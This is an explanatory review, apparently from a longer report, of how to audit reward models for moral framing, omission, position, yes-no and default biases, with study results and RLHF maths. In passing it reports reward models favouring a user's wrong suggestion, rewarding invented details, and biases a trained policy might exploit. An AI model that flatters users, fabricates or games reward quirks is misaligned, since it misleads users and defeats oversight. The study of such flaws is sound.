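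A one-word reply is easy to control but unlike the replies a reward model usually scores. The auditor should repeat the test with replies of two or three sentences, like those a chatbot might give. If the omission bias is 0.6 with one-word replies but absent with longer ones, it may have little influence on training.

To check that the test can find a bias when there is one, an auditor could also train a small reward model on labels with a framing effect of known size and run the whole procedure on it. Wang and colleagues similarly planted known biases to see whether their method would recover them. If the planted effect is 1.0 and the test reports 0.2, the real model could have a large bias even if its result is small.

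### New scenarios

A model may do well on a famous item, which probably appears many times in its training text, and still fail on a new one. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely than the first. Jev answered correctly all 500 times on the well-known version of the question and incorrectly all 500 times on a version with new details.

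Editing the scenario changed the framing result too. In the original disease problem, describing deaths raised the probability of the gamble by 34 points, but in the edited version it lowered the probability by 11. An auditor with only the original would have concluded that Jev has a strong human-like framing effect, and one with only the edited version would have concluded the opposite. Imperatrice and colleagues do not claim that Jev memorised the originals, and two scenarios are too few to establish the typical effect.

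Running both famous and new items is better than dropping the famous ones, because the famous items have the best human data and a large gap between results on the two sets is itself a warning. Besides changing the setting and the numbers, an auditor can take new items from recent events. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Reddit posts from the first three months of 2025 to limit the overlap with the chatbots' training data. Newer models will have been trained on those posts, so an auditor has to choose or write fresh items for each audit. The auditor also has to ask people to answer them, since nobody will have measured the human effect.

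### Intervals that count scenarios

Computers can produce thousands of scores in minutes, which makes it easy to report results with misleading precision. After the surprising result on the activist question, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 further scenarios and ran each one 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses. But it was wrong every time on nine scenarios and right every time on eleven. Repeating a scenario mostly produced the same answer, so the study has 30 pieces of evidence about this kind of question, not 15,000. Huang likewise bases the margins of error on at most 18 dilemmas, despite collecting 1.35 million answers.

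The same applies to paraphrases. Suppose the framing effect varies from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of 0.8, and from paraphrase to paraphrase within a scenario with a standard deviation of 0.4. An auditor has 20 scenarios with ten paraphrased pairs each. Treating the 200 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.06. The correct figure is

√(0.8² / 20 + 0.4² / 200) = 0.18

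which is almost three times as large. Doubling the number of paraphrases leaves it at 0.18, while doubling the number of scenarios lowers it to 0.13.

A clustered bootstrap gives an interval that accounts for this. The auditor draws 20 scenarios at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps every version and paraphrase of each scenario drawn. She calculates the average effect, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two reward models, she uses the same draws for both. If the developer can supply several copies of a model from separate training runs, she draws those at random too, because a second run on the same data can produce a model with somewhat different preferences. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with five copies of each model.

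These figures can also be used to choose the size of an audit. If the standard deviation between scenarios is 0.8, an audit needs about 32 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4, the corrected average for framing in people. It needs about 56 to have the same chance of detecting a shift of 0.3, the small human shift in the footbridge case. Forty scenarios, each with four versions, five paraphrases, four kinds of label and two replies, require 6,400 scores. A reward model can produce those quickly and cheaply, so most of the audit's cost comes from writing the scenarios and paying people to check and answer them.

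## What tests of reward models have found

No published study appears to have given a reward model moral dilemmas in matched wordings, in sequence or with different defaults. Lee and colleagues, for instance, built their omission benchmark for chatbots. The closest evidence comes from experiments on one-word answers, quiz questions and oddities of style.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues gave ten publicly downloadable reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every entry in its vocabulary (the list of words, word fragments and symbols from which it builds text) as an answer. The six models built on Meta's Llama each scored about 128,000 answers, and the four built on Google's Gemma each scored 256,000. Nine of the models were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models.

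One developer's Gemma-based reward model scored "LOVE" highest, while its Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. Capitalization also affected scores, with the Llama-based model giving "LOVE" 3.25 and "love" 2.28. If the scores followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, this 0.97 margin would mean that 72 people in 100 prefer the answer in capitals. An auditor who uses one-word replies such as "Yes" and "No" should therefore score each in several forms and average the results.

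Christian and colleagues then looked at how the scores varied with sentiment, using published lists that classify words as pleasant or unpleasant, one of which rates them from −5 to 5. For each model, they fitted one line to the positive words and another to the negative words. A steeper line means that the score changes more with each point of sentiment. With the "best thing ever" prompt, the line for positive words was steeper in nine of the ten models. With the "worst thing ever" prompt, negative words scored higher and their line was steeper on average, but only five models showed this pattern individually. At least four models therefore had a steeper line for positive words with the first prompt and for negative words with the second.

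Common words also tended to score higher. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Pleasant words are more common in English, which could explain some of the effect. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, it remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They compare it to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they encounter often, but suspect that it comes from the language model underlying each reward model.

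To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used votes from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) between a model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29, which means the two rankings put about 65 pairs in 100 in the same order. Models agreed with each other on about 78 in 100. The correlation with the human ranking was weaker among the 100 items that people ranked lowest (0.08) than among the 100 they ranked highest (0.19).

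Some of the disagreements would distort a moral test. Users ranked "Black people" around 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the models on average ranked it around 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to score the names of identity groups lower because those names appear disproportionately in the unsafe replies that annotators reject. If a dilemma mentions the victims' ethnicity or religion, the margin may reflect this penalty as well as the choice in the dilemma.

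The site's users aren't a representative sample, and they see pictures that aren't given to the reward models. They are also never asked which item ranks lower, so the votes can't show whether a negative question changes people's rankings.

### Why "best" and "worst" are not a matched pair

Christian and colleagues describe the change in slopes as a framing effect that mirrors human behaviour. But someone with perfectly consistent values could produce the same pattern, because the "best" and "worst" questions have different answers. For example, a teacher might think that love is better than lunch, lunch better than traffic, and traffic better than war. She marks each word from 0 to 3 as an answer to each question.

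| Answer | "What is the best thing ever?" | "What is the worst thing ever?" |
|---|---|---|
| Love | 3 | 0 |
| Lunch | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic | 0 | 1 |
| War | 0 | 3 |

Her marks distinguish among the good things under the first question and among the bad things under the second. She hasn't changed her mind, because "traffic" and "war" are both useless answers to the first question.

The same reasoning explains why a model's scores for "worst" aren't the reverse of its scores for "best". Christian and colleagues found many entries that scored badly under both questions. A fragment of computer code, for example, is a poor answer to either. A few entries scored well under both, including "impossible" and "depends", which is a defensible answer to either question.

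The human experiment they cite as a parallel does use a matched pair. In *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), the psychologist Eldar Shafir gave people pairs of options in which one was unremarkable and the other had more striking advantages and drawbacks. In one problem, some participants decided which of two parents should get sole custody of a child, and others decided which parent should be denied it. Awarding custody to one parent means denying it to the other, so if the question made no difference, the share awarding custody to the more striking parent and the share denying it to that parent would add up to 100%. Instead, 64% awarded that parent custody and 55% denied it, a total of 119%. Expressed as log-odds, the margins in favour of that parent are 0.58 and −0.20.

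Shafir's explanation was that people look for reasons in favour when they choose and reasons against when they reject. However, the effect has not replicated well. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of his problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave similar results to the original, two gave opposite results, and four showed no effect. The average effect was −0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 in the original. The total was 102% for the custody problem and 96% for a choice between two holidays, the example that Christian and colleagues use.

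The replication did find a different pattern. In one choice between lotteries, 82% chose the more striking lottery and 31% rejected it, which gives margins of 1.50 when people choose and 0.79 when they reject. In an election problem, only 9% chose the more striking candidate and 71% rejected that candidate, which gives margins of −2.28 and −0.89. In both problems, asking people to choose strengthened the preference they already had. Chandrashekar and colleagues attribute this to the accentuation hypothesis, an earlier idea that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection and so give more weight to differences between the options when choosing.

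The choosing question raised the lottery's margin by 0.71 and lowered the candidate's by 1.39. An auditor could easily miss such shifts, because opposite movements can cancel out across many problems. Plotting each item's margin under one question against its margin under the other would reveal them. If the points fall on a line with a slope of 1 that doesn't pass through the origin, the wording shifts every margin by the same amount, whereas a different slope means the wording scales the margins up or down.

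### A choose-or-reject test for reward models

Shafir's custody problem could become a proper test of invariance in a reward model. The prompt describes two parents, says that exactly one will get custody, and asks either who should be awarded custody or who should be denied it. The auditor scores the replies "Parent A" and "Parent B" under both questions and calculates

award margin = r(award, "Parent B") − r(award, "Parent A")

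deny margin = r(deny, "Parent A") − r(deny, "Parent B")

The second line reverses the order of subtraction because denying Parent A custody gives it to Parent B. Both margins therefore measure how much higher the model scores the answer that gives Parent B custody, and they must be equal if the model is invariant.

A reward model's preference for a label can look like a framing effect in this test. Suppose a model has no framing effect but adds 0.3 to the score of any reply that says "Parent B". The award margin rises by 0.3 and the deny margin falls by 0.3, so the auditor finds a difference of 0.6. The auditor can remove this difference by swapping the two descriptions in half of the prompts, so that the more striking parent is A in one half and B in the other, and then averaging the margins for that parent under each question.

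The test would also be relevant to how annotators label data. Christian and colleagues point out that annotators usually pick the better reply, never the worse one. They suggest that this may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad replies. A developer could check by asking a random half of annotators which reply is worse. If their answers are exactly the reverse of the other group's, the question doesn't affect the labels. If the accentuation hypothesis holds for chatbot replies, asking for the worse one would produce smaller margins.

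### Moving the right answer around a list

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of position effects in reward models. The researchers tested four recent reward models and an older one built on the small language model DeBERTa, using four sets of questions on school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. All five models score one reply at a time, so the relevant position is the option's place in the prompt.

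In the first format, the prompt listed four options labelled A to D, and each reply gave the letter and text of one option, starting with a such phrase as "The answer is B". The researchers put the correct option in each position in turn and recorded how often the model scored the correct reply highest. In the second format, the prompt listed the options in a sentence without letters, with the correct one first or last.

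Fein and colleagues summarise the deviations as 2 to 28%. For the lettered format, their detailed results give the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, which ranges from 0.8 to 27.7 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst positions can be much larger than the standard deviation. For example, accuracies of 70%, 60%, 60% and 50% have a standard deviation of about 7 points but a gap of 20. For the format without letters, they report the gap in accuracy between first and last place, which ranges from 0 to 37.2 points. The table shows two of the four question sets, with all figures in percentage points. MMLU is a large collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects.

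| Reward model | Lettered list, maths (standard deviation) | Lettered list, MMLU (standard deviation) | Sentence, maths (first–last gap) | Sentence, MMLU (first–last gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

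DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the other four favoured the first over the last. The Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, but its accuracy on maths questions changed by 24 points when the correct answer moved from one end of the sentence to the other. The change on MMLU was under 2 points. Because the effect depends heavily on the subject, a small position effect on exam questions is weak evidence that the same model would show a small effect on moral questions.

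The lettered format can't separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A, because the first option is always A and the reply repeats the letter. Position effects still appear in the sentence format, which avoids this problem.

The three Skywork models went through the same training procedure but started from different language models, and their gaps on maths in the sentence format were 4, 8 and 24 points. Annotators' habits alone don't easily explain differences that large, so the starting model, or its size, probably matters.

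All of these questions have a correct answer, so the researchers could measure the effect as lost accuracy. For a moral dilemma, an auditor would instead have to measure it as half the difference between the margins in the two orders. The effect could matter more in practice for hard dilemmas, because their margins are probably small. Fein and colleagues also tried to remove position effects from the models' internal activations, with mixed results.

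### User opinions and hedged answers

Two other experiments by Fein and colleagues show what an auditor has to keep constant. In one, they took questions that a reward model could already answer and added to the prompt a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. This resembles a framing effect, because changing the prompt altered which reply won, but a change of frame shouldn't add information, as the user's opinion does.

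Agreeing with a user's factual mistake is clearly wrong, but it is less clear whether moral advice should agree with the user's opinion. If a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home and says she is leaning towards it, her leaning may be a good reason to favour that option. A framing test should therefore leave the user's opinion out of both prompts. Even a phrase such as "I was going to tell him, but" could change the margin.

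In the other experiment, the researchers compared direct replies with replies that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the correct reply had this hedge, the models chose it over an incorrect one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Replies to moral dilemmas often contain this kind of hedge. If the reply recommending the certain programme includes "probably" and the reply recommending the gamble doesn't, the difference between their scores is partly due to tone. Like any fixed advantage for one reply, the penalty cancels out when the framing effect is calculated, but it can hide reversals in which reply scores higher.

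### Automated searches and the judge they rely on

Each of these tests began with a bias someone had already thought of. Wang and colleagues tried to find unknown biases. They had a language model examine replies and their scores, then propose traits that might be raising the scores. Other language models added each trait to replies with minimal edits. The program kept the most promising traits, generated variations and tested those.

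They define a bias by comparing the reward model with an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a trait A, they calculate

R(A) = average of [score of the reply with A − score of the same reply without A]

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the reply with A, counting a tie as half

The trait counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, which means that the reward model favours the trait and the judge doesn't.

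Wang and colleagues applied this method to the Llama-based Skywork model that Fein and colleagues also tested, using 20 topics. They found 17 candidate biases across seven of the topics, and ten of the biases were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. In one case, putting three spaces between words raised the score of replies about politics. In another, where the user asked about an event that never happened, adding invented details to the reply raised its score by an average of 2.52, though the judge preferred the version with those details in only 16% of pairs.

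One of the 20 topics was moral dilemmas, such as whether a parent may secretly track a teenager's phone. None of the 17 candidates came from this topic, but that doesn't show the reward model is unbiased on it, because the definition excludes any bias that the judge shares. Suppose the reward model adds 0.6 to the score of any reply that advises doing nothing, and the judge also prefers that advice in 60% of pairs. Then J(A) is 0.6, and the trait doesn't count as a bias. Reward models and judges may well share a bias like this, since developers train both on similar human text and preferences.

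Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because the biases they found are clearly undesirable to people. This reasoning is convincing for a bias involving triple spaces, but on questions where thoughtful people disagree, the choice of judge could determine what counts as a bias.

The search also changes only replies, so it can't find framing, carry-over or default effects that originate in the prompt. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a later search that also looks for explanations of preferences between replies. It identified six mechanisms that a policy might exploit, using 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B.

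A similar search could work on prompts. A language model would reword a dilemma in many ways, and the program would keep the rewordings that most changed the difference in reward between two fixed replies. Human readers would then discard any rewording that changed the meaning. A test of invariance needs people to agree that two prompts are equivalent, so their agreement would replace the judge's taste.

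### Values that come from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model keeps value biases from its base model, the language model that developers pretrain on a large amount of text and then turn into a reward model. If a reward model's scores shift with wording, the source may therefore be the base model rather than the annotators.

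They retested ten leading Llama- and Gemma-based reward models with 54 prompts, half asking for something like the greatest thing ever and half for the worst. They compared two groups of words that psychologists use to study values: agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). For the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations and reversed for the negative prompts, as expected if they reflect different values.

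Some results from the negative prompts are harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst thing. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, again for both questions. A model that favours a word under opposite questions may favour the word itself, whatever the question. An auditor who had asked only about the greatest thing would have reported all of these results as differences in values.

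To find the source of the agency and communion gap, the researchers examined the base language models. The same gap appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to the words, even in versions that had only been pretrained. The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. The labels can't explain the difference between the two models, because both were trained on the same ones.

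Training on more comparisons, taken from another dataset, narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma models until it was small at around 100,000 comparisons. But reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. Two published reward models also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method is designed to preserve the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

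These experiments used one-word answers and measured differences in values. They didn't test whether an equivalent rewording changes a model's preference. Even so, they give an auditor a reason to test the base model as well. It doesn't produce scores, but it assigns a probability to each reply, and the logarithm of the ratio between two replies' probabilities can serve as its margin:

base framing effect = ln [P(A given x₁) / P(B given x₁)] − ln [P(A given x₂) / P(B given x₂)]

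If the disease problem shifts the base model's margin by 1.2 and the finished reward model's by 1.4, the preference data probably added little. If the base model's shift is 0, the shift arose during reward training. The two margins may be on different scales, so the auditor should compare each shift with that model's own variation across harmless paraphrases. The auditor could also train the same base model on preference data without moral questions. If the shift still appears, the labels on moral questions weren't needed to produce it.

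### Gaps in the evidence

The table lists the closest known test of each effect on a reward model.

| Effect | Closest test so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | One-word answers to "best" and "worst" questions | One dilemma in two equivalent wordings |
| Position | Lists of options in factual questions | Lists of options in moral dilemmas |
| Carry-over | None known | A dilemma with and without an earlier case and verdict |
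| Default | None known | The same options with different defaults |
| Omission bias | None known | The same outcomes with acting and not acting swapped |
| Yes-no bias | None known, though capital letters and word frequency affect one-word answers | "Yes" and "No" as replies to opposite questions |

Researchers could run most of the missing tests without special access. Many of the reward models in these studies are free to download, and the human versions of the experiments already exist.

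A first test should allow for shifts in either direction. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that framing moved the answers of seven language models in the opposite direction to people's. In the disease problem, that would mean favouring the certain programme more when outcomes are described as deaths rather than lives saved. An auditor who checked only for shifts in the human direction would pass a reward model that shifted the opposite way, even if its margin moved as much as people's.

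## What moral dilemmas reveal in chatbots, and where the bias enters

Researchers have already given moral dilemmas to finished chatbots. An auditor can learn from the results which effects to look for in a reward model and which dilemmas produce them. The results can't show that a reward model has these effects, because every stage of training shapes a chatbot's answers. A preference for inaction could enter in pretraining, in instruction tuning (training on examples of good replies), or in the final stage, which uses the reward model. A chatbot can also look unbiased when its reward model is biased, for example if the chatbot had the opposite bias before that final stage.

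### People and chatbots on the same dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies, three of which compare chatbots with people. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four chatbots (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 set the better overall outcome against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The chatbots answered the collective action problems more altruistically than people did. In the other 13 dilemmas they favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, as Dolan explains.

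The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The chatbots again favoured inaction, and most also tended to favour answering "no", which people did not. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

The third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question, while the four chatbots' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. If opinion is evenly split, these gaps correspond to margin shifts of about 0.2 for people and 0.4 to 1.4 for chatbots. Even the smallest chatbot gap was about twice the human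 one, so GPT-4o, which had been exempt from the effect, apparently showed it on these stories.

404 Media reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The chatbots also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. A 50% share is a margin of 0, and a 99.25% share is a margin of 4.9. If a preference for inaction adds to the margin for the altruistic option when altruism means doing nothing, and subtracts the same amount when it requires action, then the preferences for altruism and inaction must each be about 2.4. This is a rough estimate because the percentages are averages over four chatbots.

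The human results suggest that people don't favour inaction in everyday dilemmas, so a model that does is less likely to have learned this by copying their decisions. But annotators compare replies, and someone who would leave a meeting to help a roommate might still prefer a cautious reply when a stranger asks for advice. Nobody in these three studies compared two replies, so the results don't show whether preference labels contain the bias.

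### How much of the effect is the word "no"?

Huang repeated the yes-no test on newer chatbots, using 20 dilemmas drawn partly from the same materials. On a scale from −1 (always answering "no") to +1 (always answering "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning turned off. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a bias towards whichever answer the prompt printed last accounted for −0.21. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model had almost no tendency to reject what the question proposed, so its extreme score came from the answer format rather than a moral view.

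Reasoning before answering moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, but it did not help every model in the same way. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it removed most of the bias towards a position but not the bias towards a word. Asking a model to reason also doesn't guarantee that it will. On the "low effort" setting, Sonnet 4.6 answered 96.5% of questions without reasoning.

Huang also let the chatbots state their decisions in their own words and had two LLM judges record which course each reply recommended. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, and they never disagreed about which decision it was. The decisions closely matched the chatbots' ratings of each option, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Free-text replies resemble what a reward model normally scores, so a bias that appears only in one-word answers may have little influence on training. Free text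 removes a bias toward particular answer words, but replies can still reflect a preference for inaction, so the auditor still has to swap the outcomes of acting and not acting.

It is less clear whether chatbots lean towards "no" outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on classifying legal texts and concluded that, in English, they favour "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing, but the published counts do not support this. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so half of its answers to such pairs should be "yes". The share of "yes" answers was between 60% and 65% for four models and 49% for GPT-4o, which suggests a lean towards "yes", if anything.

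The conclusion rests on the wrong baseline. When Braun offered the Gemma model a neutral choice between two classifications, it chose the first 2,985 times and the second 409 times. Answering "no" to the "disagree" question means accepting the first classification, so a consistent model would have answered "no" 2,985 times. Gemma answered "no" 1,605 times, which Braun counted as an increase from 409 instead of a decrease from 2,985.

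### Four answer patterns in OMIT

Lee and colleagues built OMIT, their omission benchmark, from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in an existing collection. A language model rewrote each as a pair of questions in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend is waiting for permission to put it down, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the second, the friend is about to put it down, and the question is whether to stop him.

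| "Will you have him do it?" | "Will you stop him?" | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Consistently favours ending the deer's life |
| No | Yes | Consistently favours letting it live |

To find dilemmas likely to reveal the bias, the researchers had another language model answer each pair under five different moral philosophies, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of the philosophies consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Across eight chatbots, omission bias averaged about 30% on these pairs and 17% on random samples from all 657 usable pairs. OMIT's rates are therefore higher than a chatbot would show on ambiguous dilemmas in general.

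The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had lower rates in all three families tested. In the Llama family, for example, the rate was 49.1% at 8 billion parameters and 11.0% at 70 billion. Five other models had rates between 6.0% (GPT-4o) and 25.2% (GLM-4.6).

A model that answered by flipping a coin would say "no" twice on 25% of pairs, so these rates are hard to interpret without the rate of action bias, which is how often a model says "yes" twice. Gemma 3 12B did so on 0.9% of pairs, which shows a strong lean in one direction. GPT-4o's rates were 6.0% for omission and 8.7% for action, which looks more like occasional inconsistency than a bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low omission rate but an action rate of 22.7%. Like any two-version design, OMIT also can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of answering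 "no".

The researchers also tried four prompts that might reduce the bias. The table gives the average percentage of pairs in each category across the eight chatbots.

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Think step by step | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
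| Answer, imagine the opposite default, answer again | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

Step-by-step thinking cut omission bias by 16 points but raised action bias by 8 points, so only half of the reduction became consistent answers. The split was similar when the chatbot stated a principle first. For Llama 3.1 70B, that prompt reduced omission bias from 11.0% to 1.4% but raised action bias from 4.6% to 19.4%, so the model became less consistent overall. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same prompt raised omission bias from 49.1% to 89.6%.

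Lee and colleagues suggest that the two worst prompts fail because they ask for an answer first, and the chatbot then finds reasons for its initial "no". They favour prompts that bring in moral principles before the answer, but principles didn't reliably make the answers consistent. The researchers examined 517 cases in which a chatbot had shown omission bias and then thought step by step. The reasoning contained language about principles in 61% of the cases that became consistent and in 62% of those that switched to action bias, compared with 45% of those that did not change.

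An auditor who tests a remedy on a reward model should likewise report all the patterns, because a remedy that only adds a bonus for recommending action would lower the omission rate but bias the model toward action.

### Defaults and other nudges

The evidence on defaults comes from AI agents, which are chatbots that carry out tasks in several steps. Cherep, Maes and Singh adapted a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and spend points to see what is inside. Their preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), covered eight models, and the version published in 2026 covered fourteen. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) summarises the published results.

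When the game preselected a basket, people kept it about 88% of the time, and several models kept it 99% to 100% of the time. People accepted a random suggestion 35% of the time if it came early and 25% if it came late. Many models accepted early suggestions much more often than people did, but some accepted only 7% to 13% of late ones. When the game made it cheaper to look at unhelpful information, people used that information 57% of the time, and most models used it 83% to 100% of the time.

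Step-by-step prompts and examples of human play did little to close these gaps. Models built to reason at length behaved more like people, but Dolan reports that agents this robust could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run.

These percentages alone don't measure the default effect, because some players would have picked the preselected basket anyway. The game also involves no moral choice. An auditor can borrow the idea of testing defaults and suggestions separately, and of varying when the suggestion comes. But the game provides no estimate of how a default would shift a reward model's margin in a dilemma about, say, organ donation.

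### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the chatbots' biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chat, meaning any training after pretraining that turns a model into a chatbot.

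A base model may look unbiased simply because it answers erratically, but Centaur had learned to answer this kind of question and still lacked the biases, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce them. Chat fine-tuning, however, combines instruction examples, preference training and safety training, and the study can't show which of them causes the biases. Maier nevertheless told Dolan that having people rate replies is not enough to detect such biases, and that developers need tests from cognitive psychology.

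An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), came closer to separating the stages. It measured several biases, including the certainty effect. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but switch to the $3,000 when both chances are multiplied by four, to 80% and 100%. The researchers scored each model by how much more often it chose the smaller prize when that prize was certain. The base model GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and a successor also trained with RLHF scored 0.67.

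The jump from 0.24 to 0.67 suggests that preference training can strengthen a bias. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because OpenAI's models may have differed in other ways and the researchers didn't measure all the models' answers the same way. They compared the probabilities that the base model gave to each answer, but took the tuned models' choices from their written responses.

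Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained two base models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, a method they call cross-tuning, and measured 32 biases, including framing and a preference for the status quo. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models trained on the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping the models by base scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014, so even the grouping by base was loose. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

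The two conclusions are more compatible than they seem. One of the biases in the 2025 study was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 before instruction tuning and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Both base models showed little bias, but tuning moved them in opposite directions, and most of the cross-tuned versions kept the direction of their base model. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out a bias whose direction depends on the base model. A base model that passes a test, like Llama in the study by Cheung and colleagues, could still determine which bias appears after fine-tuning.

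This explanation has two weaknesses. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so effects attributed to pretraining could come from any of these differences. Itzhak and colleagues swapped only instruction data, not preference labels or reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that differences in values between base models can persist in reward models, but nobody has done the equivalent experiment with moral framing or omission bias.

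### How optimisation can enlarge a small shift

Even a reward model with a slight bias could produce a strongly biased chatbot. The odds formula in the earlier example of comforting replies follows from what the policy π maximises in the idealised final stage, the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the starting model's, and λ is again the drift penalty. For a single prompt, writing out the divergence gives

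Σ π(y) [r(y) − λ ln(π(y) / π₀(y))] = −λ Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ))]

The sum on the right is, apart from a constant, the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals that distribution. Dividing its probability for reply A by its probability for reply B gives

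π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × e^((r(A) − r(B))/λ)

If a new wording raises the margin of A over B by 0.3 and λ is 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. The next table shows how this depends on λ if the policy would otherwise give each reply half the time.

| Penalty λ | Factor by which the odds rise | New share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% |
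| 0.05 | 403 | 99.8% |

When λ is 1 and the starting model gives the replies equal probability, the policy gives each reply as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts people would choose it. A smaller λ exaggerates majorities. For example, if A's reward margin is 0.15 under one wording and −0.15 under the other, 54% of annotators would choose A under the first wording and 46% under the second. With λ at 0.1, the policy would choose A 82% of the time under the first and 18% under the second.

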